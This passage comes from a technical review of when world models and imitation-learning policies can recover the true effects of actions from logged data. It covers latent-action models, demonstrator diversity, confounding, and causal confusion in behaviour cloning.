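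To build this predictor, Zhang and colleagues start with the correct one and add a false action effect of strength c in the direction where the action varies least. In that direction, logged actions differ from the demonstrator's usual choice with variance ρ, the margin, so the false effect adds c²ρ to the error on the logs. The other actions differ from the usual choice with variance 1, so the false effect adds c² to the error on them. Setting c² = δ/ρ makes the added error δ on the logs and δ/ρ on the other actions.

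For a demonstrator who follows a linear rule plus noise of standard deviation σ, the margin is σ² and the error on other actions is δ/σ². If σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the false effect has strength √(0.01/0.01) = 1, so the prediction is off by one unit for each unit by which the action differs from the usual one. Logged actions typically differ by about 0.1, which gives a squared error of 0.01. If a planner tries an action one unit away, the squared error is 1, as large as the variance of one coordinate of the state. At σ = 0.5, the same δ allows a squared error of at most 0.04 for that action.

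In the example of the hand and the mark, a model that ignores the action makes this error. It predicts z′ = 0.5z, and when σ = 0.1 its squared error is only 0.01 higher than the correct equation's.

An engineer could easily miss such an excess. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, random disturbances alone contribute 0.8 to 0.9 to the loss, so an extra 0.01 raises it by little more than 1%. The theorem proves that a misleading predictor with this loss exists, but not that training would find it.

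The experiments test what training finds in practice. The state, the action and the observation each have two dimensions, and the observation distorts the state in one of four ways, for example by twisting it into a spiral. For each distortion and each tested value of σ from 0 to 1, the researchers trained five models on 100,000 transitions. They adjusted the demonstrator's rule so that only the variation in actions given the state changed, while the overall spread of actions stayed the same.

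At σ = 0 the models predicted the results of logged actions accurately but made large errors on actions drawn from a wider distribution. Their estimates of A and B were both wrong. This is unavoidable, because if the demonstrator always chooses a = Kz, the next state is

Az + BKz = (A + BK)z

and the logs determine only the sum A + BK. Adding any matrix M to B and subtracting MK from A leaves every logged prediction unchanged. In the example of the hand, the sum is 0.5 in all three equations. As σ increased, the errors in both matrices fell, and so did the errors on the wider set of actions. The encoder was accurate at every σ, so it did not cause the failure at σ = 0.

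The errors also affected planning. The planner chose among 210 plans by comparing each plan's predicted end point with the goal. Each plan repeated one action for six steps. Each of the 180 goals was the exact end point of one of the plans, so a perfect model would have had no error. When actions varied little, the chosen plans ended far from their goals. The average distance from the goal fell sharply as σ grew and was nearly zero at the highest values.

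Another experiment varied the representation margin while keeping the actions fully random. Errors fell smoothly as the margin went from negative to positive, with no jump at zero. A positive margin is enough for the theorem to hold, but models can do fairly well without one.

### Why the theorem does not cover the braking case

The unseen pedestrian in the braking example can enter Zhang and colleagues' equations in two ways, and each violates an assumption. If the pedestrian is part of the state, the image no longer determines the state, so g isn't invertible. If the pedestrian is part of the random disturbance, the disturbance is no longer independent of the action, because the driver brakes for the pedestrian.

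The driver in that example varies the action, but much of the variation is a response to the pedestrian. Engineers who measure conditional action variation from logs can therefore get a high figure even when little of the variation helps identify the action's effect. In the box-pushing example with σ = 0.5, the variance of the push given what the model sees is 1.25, but 1.00 of that is the operator's response to the hidden weight. Only the remaining 0.25 helps separate the effect of the push from the effect of the weight.

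### Related results for joint-embedding models

LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict an image's features rather than its pixels. Two other papers prove what such models can recover. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a method that trains an encoder without actions. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, study action-conditioned models and allow nonlinear dynamics.

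| Result | Assumed dynamics | Required actions | What the model recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Linear and Gaussian | Variation in every direction, given the state | The state up to rotation or reflection, and the average effect of every action |
| Klindt and colleagues | A Gaussian state whose coordinates drift independently | None | The state up to rotation or reflection, but no action effects |
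| Liu and colleagues | Possibly nonlinear, with separate noise for each state variable | At least 2d + 1 actions with sufficiently different effects | Each state variable separately, up to order and a change of scale, which may be nonlinear |

All three results require observations that determine the state, since an encoder can't recover information that the images don't contain. The two results that involve actions also assume that the noise is independent of the action, so neither covers the braking case.

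LeJEPA, the method that Klindt and colleagues analyse, makes the features of two nearby frames as similar as possible while keeping the overall distribution of features Gaussian. Their proof also uses Hermite polynomials. If a coordinate of the state has a correlation of 0.9 between the two frames, its quadratic Hermite polynomial has a correlation of 0.81 and its cubic one about 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes the frames' features less similar, so the best encoder is linear. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among the worlds they consider, only those with Gaussian states have this guarantee.

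A further theorem shows that planning in the rotated coordinates gives the same plans as planning with the true state if the costs don't change under rotation. This theorem takes the effect of each action as given. Klindt and colleagues note that a model has to learn those effects, so demonstrators still need to vary their actions.

Their experiment with Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, suggests that goal-directed behaviour can also harm the encoder. They trained one set of encoders on images of poses sampled from a Gaussian and another on images recorded while a trained policy moved the arm. A linear function of the joint angles explained 95% of the variation in the learned features in the best Gaussian case, but never more than 50% with the policy's images. The policy kept the wrist near two extreme positions much of the time, so its data were far from Gaussian.

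It is hard to say how much of this gap comes from the policy's narrow behaviour, because the recordings violated several assumptions at once, including the assumption that both joints change at the same rate. The researchers also scored all encoders on Gaussian poses, which favours those trained on such poses. The loss of information was smaller than one might infer from the 50% figure. When the paired frames were eight steps apart, a linear readout from the features still recovered each joint angle fairly well, with R² (the share of variance explained) around 0.8. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions.

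Liu and colleagues use the actions to separate the state variables. A rotated description of the state mixes these variables, for example by storing the sum and difference of two joint angles. If the actions change each variable's movement or noise in different enough ways, only a description that keeps the variables separate fits all the actions. For a state with five variables, the theorem requires 11 such actions. The proof compares these actions in the same state, so a demonstrator who always takes the same action in that state does not provide the necessary data.

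In their simulations with five state variables, the average correlation between the learned and true variables rose from 0.86 with five different actions to 0.96 with 50. Each episode used a single action throughout, so the action never depended on the current state, whereas a skilled operator's actions do. When the researchers removed parts of the observation, so that it no longer determined the state, the correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.53.

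They also trained their model on recordings of three kinds of robot and tested it on two others. After 20 predicted steps, R² was still above 0.90 on both new robots. A comparable model trained with LeWorldModel's method scored 0.01 on one and 0.52 on the other. This is good evidence that the predictions transfer between robots. But the test used the actions in the recordings, so it doesn't show how well either model predicts the results of actions that the demonstrator would not have chosen.

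### How a network comes to ignore the action

If several predictors fit the logs equally well, the architecture and the training method decide which one the network learns. One possibility is a predictor that ignores its action input. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, point out that if the demonstrator always takes action π(z) in state z, the predictor

T̂(z, a) = T(z, π(z))

has no training error in a deterministic world, where T gives the true next state. Whatever action the planner proposes, this predictor returns the result of the demonstrator's usual one. If the demonstrator's action varies a little, a network that ignores it predicts the average result of the demonstrator's choices and pays only a small penalty.

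To look for this behaviour, Nam and colleagues measured how much LeWorldModel's internal features change when they replace the recorded action with others:

S(s) = average over a′ of ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖

Here s is the observed state, a is the recorded action, a′ runs over nine fixed alternatives, and φ is the vector of features. The alternatives are within the range of actions in the training data.

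In four simulated tasks, this sensitivity was lower where the demonstrator's goal left little choice of action. In Push-T, a disc pushes a T-shaped block to a target position, and demonstrators far from the block nearly always move towards it. In TwoRoom, they head for the passage between the rooms. One would expect this pattern from a network that partly relies on the demonstrator's habits. But the evidence is indirect because, as Nam and colleagues acknowledge, low sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean wrong predictions. Some of the difference may also be physical. For example, an action near the block can move both the disc and the block, so it should change the prediction more.

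AnyGoal also tests planning for a new task with models trained on demonstrations of another task in the same environment. The new task combines positions and actions that are individually familiar but rarely occur together in training. In Avoid-T, for example, the disc must reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it must place the block across the target to form a plus shape, and in Antigoal, it must push the block away from the target.

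The table shows the percentage of successful plans for three image-based models and for a predictor given the simulator's true positions and angles. Sensorimotor World Model resembles LeWorldModel, but it is also trained so that the action between successive frames can be inferred from their features. DINO-WM uses an existing image encoder, pretrained on a large image collection.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | Predictor with true state |
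|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T | 27.3 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 100.0 |
| Stack-T | 46.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 70.7 |
| Antigoal | 56.7 | 50.7 | 42.0 | 81.3 |

LeWorldModel does badly on Avoid-T, although the task only requires moving the disc through empty space. Ignoring the action probably doesn't fully explain this. The predictor given the true state learned from the same demonstrations and succeeded every time, so the demonstrations varied enough for that network to learn how the disc moves. LeWorldModel's prediction error over a single five-step block of actions was also only 1.4 times as high on Avoid-T as on Push-T. Its encoder may represent unfamiliar arrangements of disc and block poorly, or distances between its features may not reflect distances in the world well. Sensorimotor World Model's result suggests that features preserving information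 about the action can help, but that model lost the most on Stack-T.

Tasks that require contact are harder even with the true state. The true-state predictor's prediction error on Stack-T was 476 times its error on Push-T. The ratio is so large partly because the Push-T error was tiny, about 0.000005, and the Stack-T error was still only about 0.002. But success also fell from 92.7% to 70.7%. In a task where a robot arm has to grip a cube by opposite edges, two of the three true-state predictors had prediction errors roughly 1,000 times those on the original task.

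Nam and colleagues explain the difference between free movement and contact by what each outcome depends on. In empty space, a command moves the disc the same way wherever the block is, so a network that has learned this can predict the result of a familiar action when the block is in an unfamiliar position. When the disc touches the block, the result also depends on the point of contact and the block's angle, so the training data must cover combinations of command, contact point, and angle. In general, if each part of the next state depends on only a few variables, the data need to cover only combinations of those variables. The network must also learn these dependences correctly, and Nam and colleagues don't claim that expert demonstrations alone ensure this.

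The linear world of Zhang and colleagues is the most favourable case. One matrix B describes the effect of an action in every state, so varying the actions in one part of the state space reveals their effect everywhere. With contact, varying the movements freely in empty space is not enough. If the operator always pushes the block in the same way, the effects of other pushes remain undetermined.

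## When the video has no recorded actions

The results so far assume that the log contains the demonstrator's actions, but most video on the internet doesn't include them. A video of a hand opening a jar, for example, doesn't record the movements as numbers that a model could take as input. Researchers therefore train latent-action models, which infer a code from successive frames and use it in place of the missing action.

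### Inferring a code from two frames

Genie, a system from Google DeepMind, applied this idea to internet video. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, trained it on 30,000 hours of people playing two-dimensional platform games, with no record of the buttons they pressed. The latent-action part works in four steps:

1. An encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and computes a code for the change.
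2. A bottleneck replaces that code with the nearest of eight entries in a learned table.
3. A decoder receives the earlier frames and the table entry, but not the next frame, and predicts the next frame.
4. Training adjusts the encoder, table and decoder together to reduce the prediction error.

With only one earlier frame, this is

z = encoder(oₜ, oₜ₊₁), ôₜ₊₁ = decoder(oₜ, z), loss = ‖ôₜ₊₁ − oₜ₊₁‖²

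Without a bottleneck, the encoder could pass the whole next frame to the decoder. A choice among eight entries carries only three bits, so the code can convey little more than the most useful fact about the change between frames. In a platform game, that fact is often whether the character ran or jumped.

A larger network then learns to generate video from past frames and codes. To play, a user supplies a starting image and picks one of the eight codes at each step. Users don't know in advance what each code does, but Bruce and colleagues found that its effect stayed the same across different images, so people could learn what each one does.

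### Why a code need not be an action

A code lowers the loss whenever it helps to predict the next frame, whatever caused the change. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives the example of a video of a television whose channel changes. Someone off camera may be using a remote control, or the television may be broken and changing channels by itself. A model with two codes could learn "the channel changes" and "the channel stays the same" in both cases, and predict the new channel equally well, but if the television is broken, the first code doesn't correspond to an action anyone can take.

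The codes for the mug of water could likewise come to mean "spill" and "no spill". A planner that searches over codes would then pick "no spill", as if it could choose the outcome directly.

*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) proves that if the encoder and decoder are linear, and changes between frames are uncorrelated with the current frame, training amounts to principal component analysis of those changes. The code therefore keeps the directions with the largest variance. If camera shake alters the pixels more than the robot arm does, a one-number code will record the shake.

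Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, extend the linear analysis to scenes with a background that changes independently of the agent. The decoder gets information about the new background only through the code. They prove that if the background varies in every direction of the observation space, every code with the lowest possible loss depends on the background.

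They also tested a nonlinear model on real robot recordings, using copies of the videos in which another robot makes the same movements. They computed a code from an original first frame and a second frame showing the other robot, then gave the decoder that code and the same first frame. The decoder mostly drew the other robot, so the code had carried the robot's appearance as well as its movement. The match to the original robot's next frame was 7.3 decibels lower than with codes from matching frames, while the match to the other robot's next frame was only 1.9 decibels lower.

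In more varied video, more things besides the agent cause change. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a large collection of YouTube videos and found codes for events such as a person entering the room. They could apply such a code from one video to another. They wanted codes to cover the actions of everyone in the scene, but a robot can't make a person walk in. They also note that codes may capture leaves moving on a tree. Tightening the bottleneck doesn't reliably remove such changes, because it limits how much a code can hold without selecting for what the agent caused.

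Codes can be identifiable if nothing happens by chance. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, assumes a finite set of actions and a next frame that depends only on the current frame and the action. The theorem also requires that:

- an action's effect varies continuously with the current frame, and different actions always have different effects;
- the frames in which demonstrators take a given action form one connected region;
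- the regions for any two actions overlap.

Lachapelle then proves that a suitably trained encoder recovers the actions up to relabelling. Without such conditions, a code could mean "left" in one scene and "right" in another. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, the decoder can ignore the code, as the predictors in the previous section could ignore a recorded action. The television that changes channels by itself violates the assumption that nothing happens by chance.

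### Comparing demonstrators

For worlds where some changes happen by chance, Schur's solution is to compare several demonstrators. If the channel changes equally often whoever is watching, the television is probably responsible. If it changes more often for some viewers, and viewers can affect it only through the remote, their use of the remote must explain the difference.

The learner observes the current frame o, the next frame o′ and the demonstrator's identity e, but not the action a. It knows the number of possible actions, k. Each demonstrator has a behaviour policy πₑ(a | o), while the effects of actions are the same for everyone:

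p(o′ | o, e) = Σₐ p(o′ | o, a) · πₑ(a | o)

For a given current frame, we can write the demonstrators' distributions over next frames as a matrix product, P = TΠ. Each column of P is one demonstrator's distribution, which the learner can estimate from the recordings. Each column of T is the unknown distribution over next frames that one action produces, and each column of Π contains one demonstrator's unknown action probabilities.

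Here is a small case. Three viewers can press a button on the remote or leave it alone, and the learner sees how often the channel changes for each. Two explanations fit:

| Viewer | Channel changes in the recordings | Presses, if the equipment is unreliable | Presses, if the equipment is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the equipment is unreliable, the channel changes 90% of the time after a press and 10% of the time without one. If it is reliable, the channel changes after every press and never without one. More recordings of the same viewers can't show which of these is true.

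Schur chooses the explanation with the smallest determinant det(TᵀT), which measures how far apart the actions' effects are. Here the determinant equals the squared difference between the two probabilities of a channel change. It is (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64 for the unreliable equipment and 1 for the reliable equipment, so Schur picks the unreliable equipment. No smaller value is possible, because the two probabilities must span the range from 10% to 90%.

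This choice is correct if viewer 1 always presses and viewer 2 never does. The theorem guarantees this through a diversity condition called "sufficiently scattered", which for two actions requires one demonstrator who always takes the first and another who always takes the second. If the most active viewer pressed 75% of the time and the least active 25%, the unreliable equipment would produce changes 70% and 30% of the time. The method would then estimate that pressing raises the probability of a change by 40 percentage points, when the true increase is 80.

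With three actions, the condition can be drawn on a triangle. Each corner represents always taking one action, and each demonstrator's action probabilities are a point in the triangle. The smallest convex polygon containing these points must also contain the triangle's inscribed circle, and a further condition excludes borderline cases. Six demonstrators would be enough if each took one action 80% of the time and another 20%, with a different ordered pair for each demonstrator, so no one has to take the same action every time. But because the circle touches all three sides, some points must lie on each side, where the probability of one action is zero. For every action, then, some demonstrators must never take it in that situation.

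Theorem 4.1 states that minimising the determinant recovers T and Π up to relabelling if the diversity condition holds and P has rank k. In the television example, this recovers one action with a 90% chance of changing the channel and another with a 10% chance, but not which of them is pressing the button.

The same label could also stand for different actions in different frames. Schur proves that a single relabelling applies everywhere if the possible observations form a connected space, the effects vary continuously across it, and no two actions ever have the same effect. A few recordings with known actions are then enough to show which action each label stands for. If the observations fall into separate regions, each region needs its own labelled examples. Schur derives a training loss for neural networks from the theorem, but doesn't test it on video.

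### When demonstrators differ in more than their actions

The theorem assumes that a demonstrator's identity affects the next frame only through the action: p(o′ | o, a, e) = p(o′ | o, a). This exclusion restriction also matters when researchers use differences between policies to identify the effects of recorded actions.

This assumption can fail when demonstrators work in different environments. Suppose two people never touch a remote, but one person's television changes channels by itself 10% of the time and the other's does so 40% of the time. If the method is set to find two actions, it will attribute the difference to an action that raises the rate from 10% to 40% and that the second person always takes. In robot videos, a slippery table in one laboratory could cause the same error. The error does not arise if the current frame reveals the difference, because the theorem compares demonstrators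 who face the same frame.

The assumption can fail when demonstrators see different things, even if they all work in the same place. In the braking example, suppose one driver notices hidden pedestrians, while another can't see them and brakes at random. Collisions follow braking more often for the first driver, because only that driver's braking is evidence of a pedestrian.

Suppose the recordings contain only drivers who react to pedestrians. One brakes for them 90% of the time and another 50%, and both brake 10% of the time when nobody is there. Their overall collision rates are 1.7% and 4.5%. If the next frame shows only whether a collision happened, the method will return these two rates as the effects of the two actions. The correct rates are 1% with braking and 8% without. The method's codes would represent attentive and inattentive driving, and a planner can't choose either one as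 a single movement.

A driver who always brakes and one who never brakes would help identify the effects of braking, because their actions can't depend on a hidden pedestrian. If all drivers meet pedestrians equally often, the outcomes of these two drivers give the interventional distributions for braking and not braking. With two actions, the diversity condition requires exactly these two kinds of driver, but a learner without action labels can't check that they exist.

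Some violations can be detected from the recordings. If the assumption holds and there are k actions, every demonstrator's distribution of next frames must be a mixture of the same k distributions. In the example of the teddy and the grizzly, suppose the video shows only the result of each meeting. An agent that always hugs gets a good hug half the time and a bad one half the time. One that always runs away gets neither. One that hugs only teddies gets a good hug half the time and runs away otherwise, and no mixture of the other two agents' results matches this. An analyst who knows that there are two actions can therefore reject the assumption, but one who doesn't might conclude that there are three. The two televisions and the two attentive drivers would both pass this check.

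If some recordings include actions, researchers can test the exclusion restriction more directly by comparing what happens after different demonstrators take the same action in the same situation. A difference in outcomes contradicts the restriction. Agreement is weaker evidence for it when all the demonstrators have similar hidden information.

In earlier work, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2025), *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets*, use videos of two agents to separate the parts of a scene that an agent controls from the parts it doesn't. The controlled parts should change differently in the two sets of videos, while the background should change in the same way. Their proof relies on a related assumption, that the agents' choices don't depend on the background. They take this assumption from previous work, where the justification was that experts wouldn't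 base decisions on noise. That is plausible when the background is moving leaves, but a robot in a crowded corridor has to react to people it doesn't control.

### The Causally Debiased Latent Action Model

Most current systems try to keep irrelevant changes out of the code rather than compare demonstrators. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present one such method, CD-LAM, in *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*. They started from *DreamDojo* (2026), a world model that learns from human video by using latent actions as substitute labels and later adapts to robot commands.

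Wei and colleagues found several faults in DreamDojo's codes. Two identical frames should produce a code near zero, but often didn't. Small artificial camera shifts changed the code substantially. Codes from the same video tended to be similar even when the actions differed. After DreamDojo was adapted to a robot, the generated arm kept moving when the researchers set every command to zero.

They call this confounding, but in the earlier sections a confounder influences the action, as a hidden pedestrian influences what a driver does. Their confounders are features of the scene, such as the background, that enter the code and so become part of the action input, whether or not they influenced what the demonstrator did.

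CD-LAM changes the training of the encoder in three ways:

- Errors on the hand or robot and the objects it handles count 50 times as much as errors on the background. An existing image-segmentation model marks these regions.
- Codes for the same kind of action, such as pouring or opening, move closer together, while codes for different kinds move apart. The labels come from verbs in the datasets' descriptions.
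- Identical frames should give a code near zero, and a further penalty limits how much information a code carries.

The researchers then retrained the world model with the new codes. Finally, they trained a small network to convert robot commands into codes, and they trained the world model on about 300 hours of robot video with recorded commands.

Action following was measured by tracking points on the robot and the objects it handled, and comparing their movements in generated and reference videos. The table gives the average error in pixels for models with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. With zero commands, the reference is a motionless scene.

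| Input to the model | DreamDojo 2B | CD-LAM 2B | DreamDojo 14B | CD-LAM 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes from human video | 34.00 | 19.63 | 40.29 | 29.87 |
| Recorded robot commands | 12.63 | 8.24 | 11.11 | 7.73 |
| Zero commands | 10.71 | 5.03 | 9.36 | 2.18 |
| Commands from another video | 24.36 | 22.55 | 24.82 | 21.11 |

With recorded commands, the error fell by 35% in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one. The larger CD-LAM model matched DreamDojo with less than a twelfth as many training updates on robot data, not counting the earlier retraining.

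The error fell by only 7% and 15% when the commands came from another video, which is a harder test because no operator chose them for the scene. Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because the same command can move different objects in a different scene. But a planner also proposes commands that no operator chose for the scene, so these smaller gains are probably a better guide than the 30% and 35% to how much the planner would benefit.

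Wei and colleagues also removed each change in turn. In a separate set of runs, the error rose from 17.23 to 19.07 pixels without the grouping by verb, and to 18.40 without the extra weight on the robot and objects. Without the third change, the code responded about five times as strongly to camera shifts, but the error fell to 16.10. Making the code less sensitive to camera shifts therefore doesn't necessarily make the model follow actions better.

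### What a few labelled actions add

Researchers often test latent-action models on simulated walking and hopping bodies with unrelated videos playing in the background. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, also changed the body's colour and shook the camera. The established method LAPO learned poor latent-action codes here. Their improved version, LAOM, uses a much larger code and predicts features instead of pixels. A linear readout recovered the true actions from LAOM's codes about eight times as accurately as from LAPO's, but policies trained on LAOM's codes did only slightly better than policies that imitated the few labelled trajectories.

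Labels helped much more when the encoder also learned from them. Nikulin and colleagues used true actions for only 2.5% of the data and trained the encoder so that a linear readout could predict those actions from the code, which raised the policies' performance 4.2-fold on average. Lee and colleagues explain the benefit in their linear model by the fact that a true action label is the same whatever the background. A code that predicts the label accurately must therefore be consistent across backgrounds, at least in the parts that the prediction uses.

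*Segment to Focus* (2026) tries to get similar benefits without labels by limiting the prediction loss to pixels that show the agent. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (Xie, Feng et al., 2026) instead compresses each frame into a small vector and trains it to distinguish that frame from its neighbours in the same video. The agent's changing pose helps make this distinction, unlike a background that looks the same in neighbouring frames.

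The table shows their results. The first column gives the share of the code's response to motion that is due to the background, averaged over four tasks. The other two columns, for the hopping task only, give the error in recovering true actions from codes and the score of a policy whose final decoder learned from 32 labelled trajectories.

| Method | Background's share | Action error | Policy score |
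|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 76% | 16.55 | 0.07 |
| LAOM | 40% | 2.70 | 0.11 |
| LAOM with 32,000 labels | 27% | 1.04 | 0.27 |
| LAOM with 128,000 labels | 25% | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Xie and colleagues | 9% | 1.14 | 0.37 |

So better training can replace many labels on this task. But on the walking task, LAOM with 128,000 labels still led by 0.55 to 0.36.

World models also need some labelled data so that a robot can use the codes. Garrido and colleagues trained a small controller to convert known actions into codes, and their model then planned about as well as models trained with action labels. In *Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories*, Alles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained on labelled and unlabelled data together, so that recorded actions and inferred codes share one representation.

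None of these labels removes a hidden confounder. Lee and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's action doesn't depend on the background, and an unrelated background video doesn't affect how a simulated body acts. But a driver does react to a pedestrian. Even if labels made the codes match "brake" and "don't brake" perfectly, the world model would still generate a pedestrian in half of the futures in which the car brakes, as it would with recorded actions.

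Converting commands into codes can reintroduce the same bias. Wei and colleagues train their conversion network mainly with squared error, which pushes its output toward the average code that followed each command in the recordings. If the codes for tilting a mug partly record whether water spilled, the average code after a fast tilt will mostly indicate no spill, because operators tilted fast when the mug was nearly empty.

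## Causal confusion in imitation learning

Recordings that include actions can also train a policy directly. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a network receives what the camera shows and learns to predict the demonstrator's action. After training, the robot carries out the predicted action without forecasting its effects. Such a policy can rely on cues that accompany the demonstrator's actions instead of those that cause them, an error researchers call causal confusion.

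*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates causal confusion with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard blacked out. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well on the recordings, but only the one trained without the dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, which happens only after the car has started to brake.

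### More input, worse control

To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained expert programs by reinforcement learning, recorded them, and cloned them. The tasks were MountainCar (rocking a car out of a valley), Hopper (controlling a simulated hopping robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One set of policies also received the previous action, either as an extra number in the state or as a small symbol on the game screen. The comparison policies received random noise in place of the extra number, or a game screen without the symbol.

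All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When they acted in the environment, the policies that did not receive the previous action as input approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The policies that did receive it needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but a lower score when it played. As in the box-pushing example, selecting the model with the lower error on held-out logs would have meant choosing the worse one.

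De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in experiments by Wang and colleagues (2019), in which policies drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. All the policies received an overhead view, and some also received the car's recent path.

| | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
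| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts vary widely (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55), but the same condition does better on all three driving measures. The comparison doesn't isolate the reason, because the past path contains more information than the previous action alone.

### The copycat problem

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) trace many such failures to the shortcut of repeating the demonstrator's previous action. Suppose a driver waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong in only one frame, when the driver switches from the brake to the throttle. In a 300-frame clip, the policy is right more than 99% of the time, but on the road it would never pull away.

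Two successive frames can reveal the previous action, so the policy doesn't need to receive it explicitly. Wen and colleagues expect the problem wherever the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the history reveals past actions.

Researchers looked for copycat policies, which tend to repeat previous actions, in six simulated robot tasks. They trained policies to imitate an expert from pairs of successive observations, then trained another network to predict each action from the previous nine. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the experts' in every task. For Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone, and for a simulated humanoid it was 0.69 and 0.018. Clones that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward, though six tasks are too few to establish a general relationship.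 A few of the clones trained to imitate a running robot never started to move.

A policy can't discard all information about the previous action, because that action is usually also the right one to take now. Wen and colleagues therefore split the policy into an encoder, which computes features, and a decoder, which turns them into an action. They also train an adversary network to predict the previous action from the features and the correct current action, while training the encoder to make that prediction fail. Since the adversary already has the current action, removing information that the two actions share wouldn't hinder it. The encoder therefore learns to remove only the information about the previous action that the current one doesn't provide. This significantly improved performance across their tasks, without further trials or help from the expert.

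### Finding out what the demonstrator responded to

De Haan and colleagues' remedy searches for the inputs that cause the expert's actions. Each of n input variables may or may not be a cause, which gives 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. One network represents the policies for all of them:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

X is the input and G is a list of n zeros and ones. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry, so a zero hides a variable from the network. Training draws G at random, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from whichever variables it can see. The demonstrations can't settle which G to use, because a policy that relies on the wrong variables can fit them just as well. The researchers tried two ways of getting the missing information:

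- **Running the policies.** They choose a G, run its policy for an episode, and record the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each variable helps, and later episodes favour the helpful ones.
- **Asking the expert.** They run a mixture of the policies and find the states where policies with different G disagree most. The expert gives the correct action in those states, and the method favours the G that best matches the answers.

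In MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies closed most of the performance gap within tens of episodes and identified the correct causes. For the Atari games, the researchers compressed each image to 30 or 50 numbers, using a network trained to keep different features of the scene separate. In Pong and UpNDown, the chosen policy did as well as one that used the same compression but whose input never included the symbol.

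Asking the expert also worked in MountainCar and Hopper, and took far fewer queries than DAgger. DAgger, an older method, repeatedly runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. It needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. On the Atari games, however, expert queries did not work. De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward.

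The search also depends on each input describing a separate feature. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs by a random rotation, the score fell from −137 to −145 with policy runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

More recent methods get the information from the demonstrators as they work. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses eye-tracking data recorded while people played 15 Atari games and drove in CARLA, a driving simulator. An extra loss term trains the network to concentrate its activity on the parts of the image where the person looked. Players don't look at a symbol showing the previous action, so the network learns to give it less weight.

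Compared with plain cloning, training with gaze raised the average Atari score by 13.0% on normal screens and 27.1% on screens with the symbol. In CARLA, it raised the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. But in 11 of the 15 Atari games, the gaze-trained policy with the symbol still scored below plain cloning without it. In Qbert, for example, the symbol cut the cloned policy's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and gaze raised it to 5,840.

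Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem. Gaze can steer a network away from a symbol in the corner that reveals the previous action, but a player has to watch the moving objects, and the objects' movement can reveal that action too.

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) instead lets people attach physical markers to the objects that matter and describe them in words. If a bowl always stands next to the cup in the demonstrations, a robot may learn to reach for the spot beside the bowl. A marker on the cup removes the ambiguity, and the robot needs it only during training. In simulation and on a real arm, robots trained this way succeeded more often than those that had to work out the relevant features themselves, especially in new situations. Users also needed less total time to teach a task.

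### Confounding or covariate shift?

Researchers disagree about why these policies fail. In de Haan and colleagues' causal graph, the previous state and action (together called Z) influence every variable in the current state, but only some of those variables influence the expert's next action. De Haan and colleagues call Z a confounder because it makes irrelevant variables, such as the dashboard light, correlate with the expert's actions.

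Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues reject this diagnosis because all the variables in those tests are observed (*Feedback in Imitation Learning*, 2021). Gasse and colleagues call it "erroneous" because the experts used no information that the learner lacked. Both groups attribute the failures to covariate shift. A cloned policy's deviations can take it into states that the expert rarely or never visited, where it performs worse (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025).

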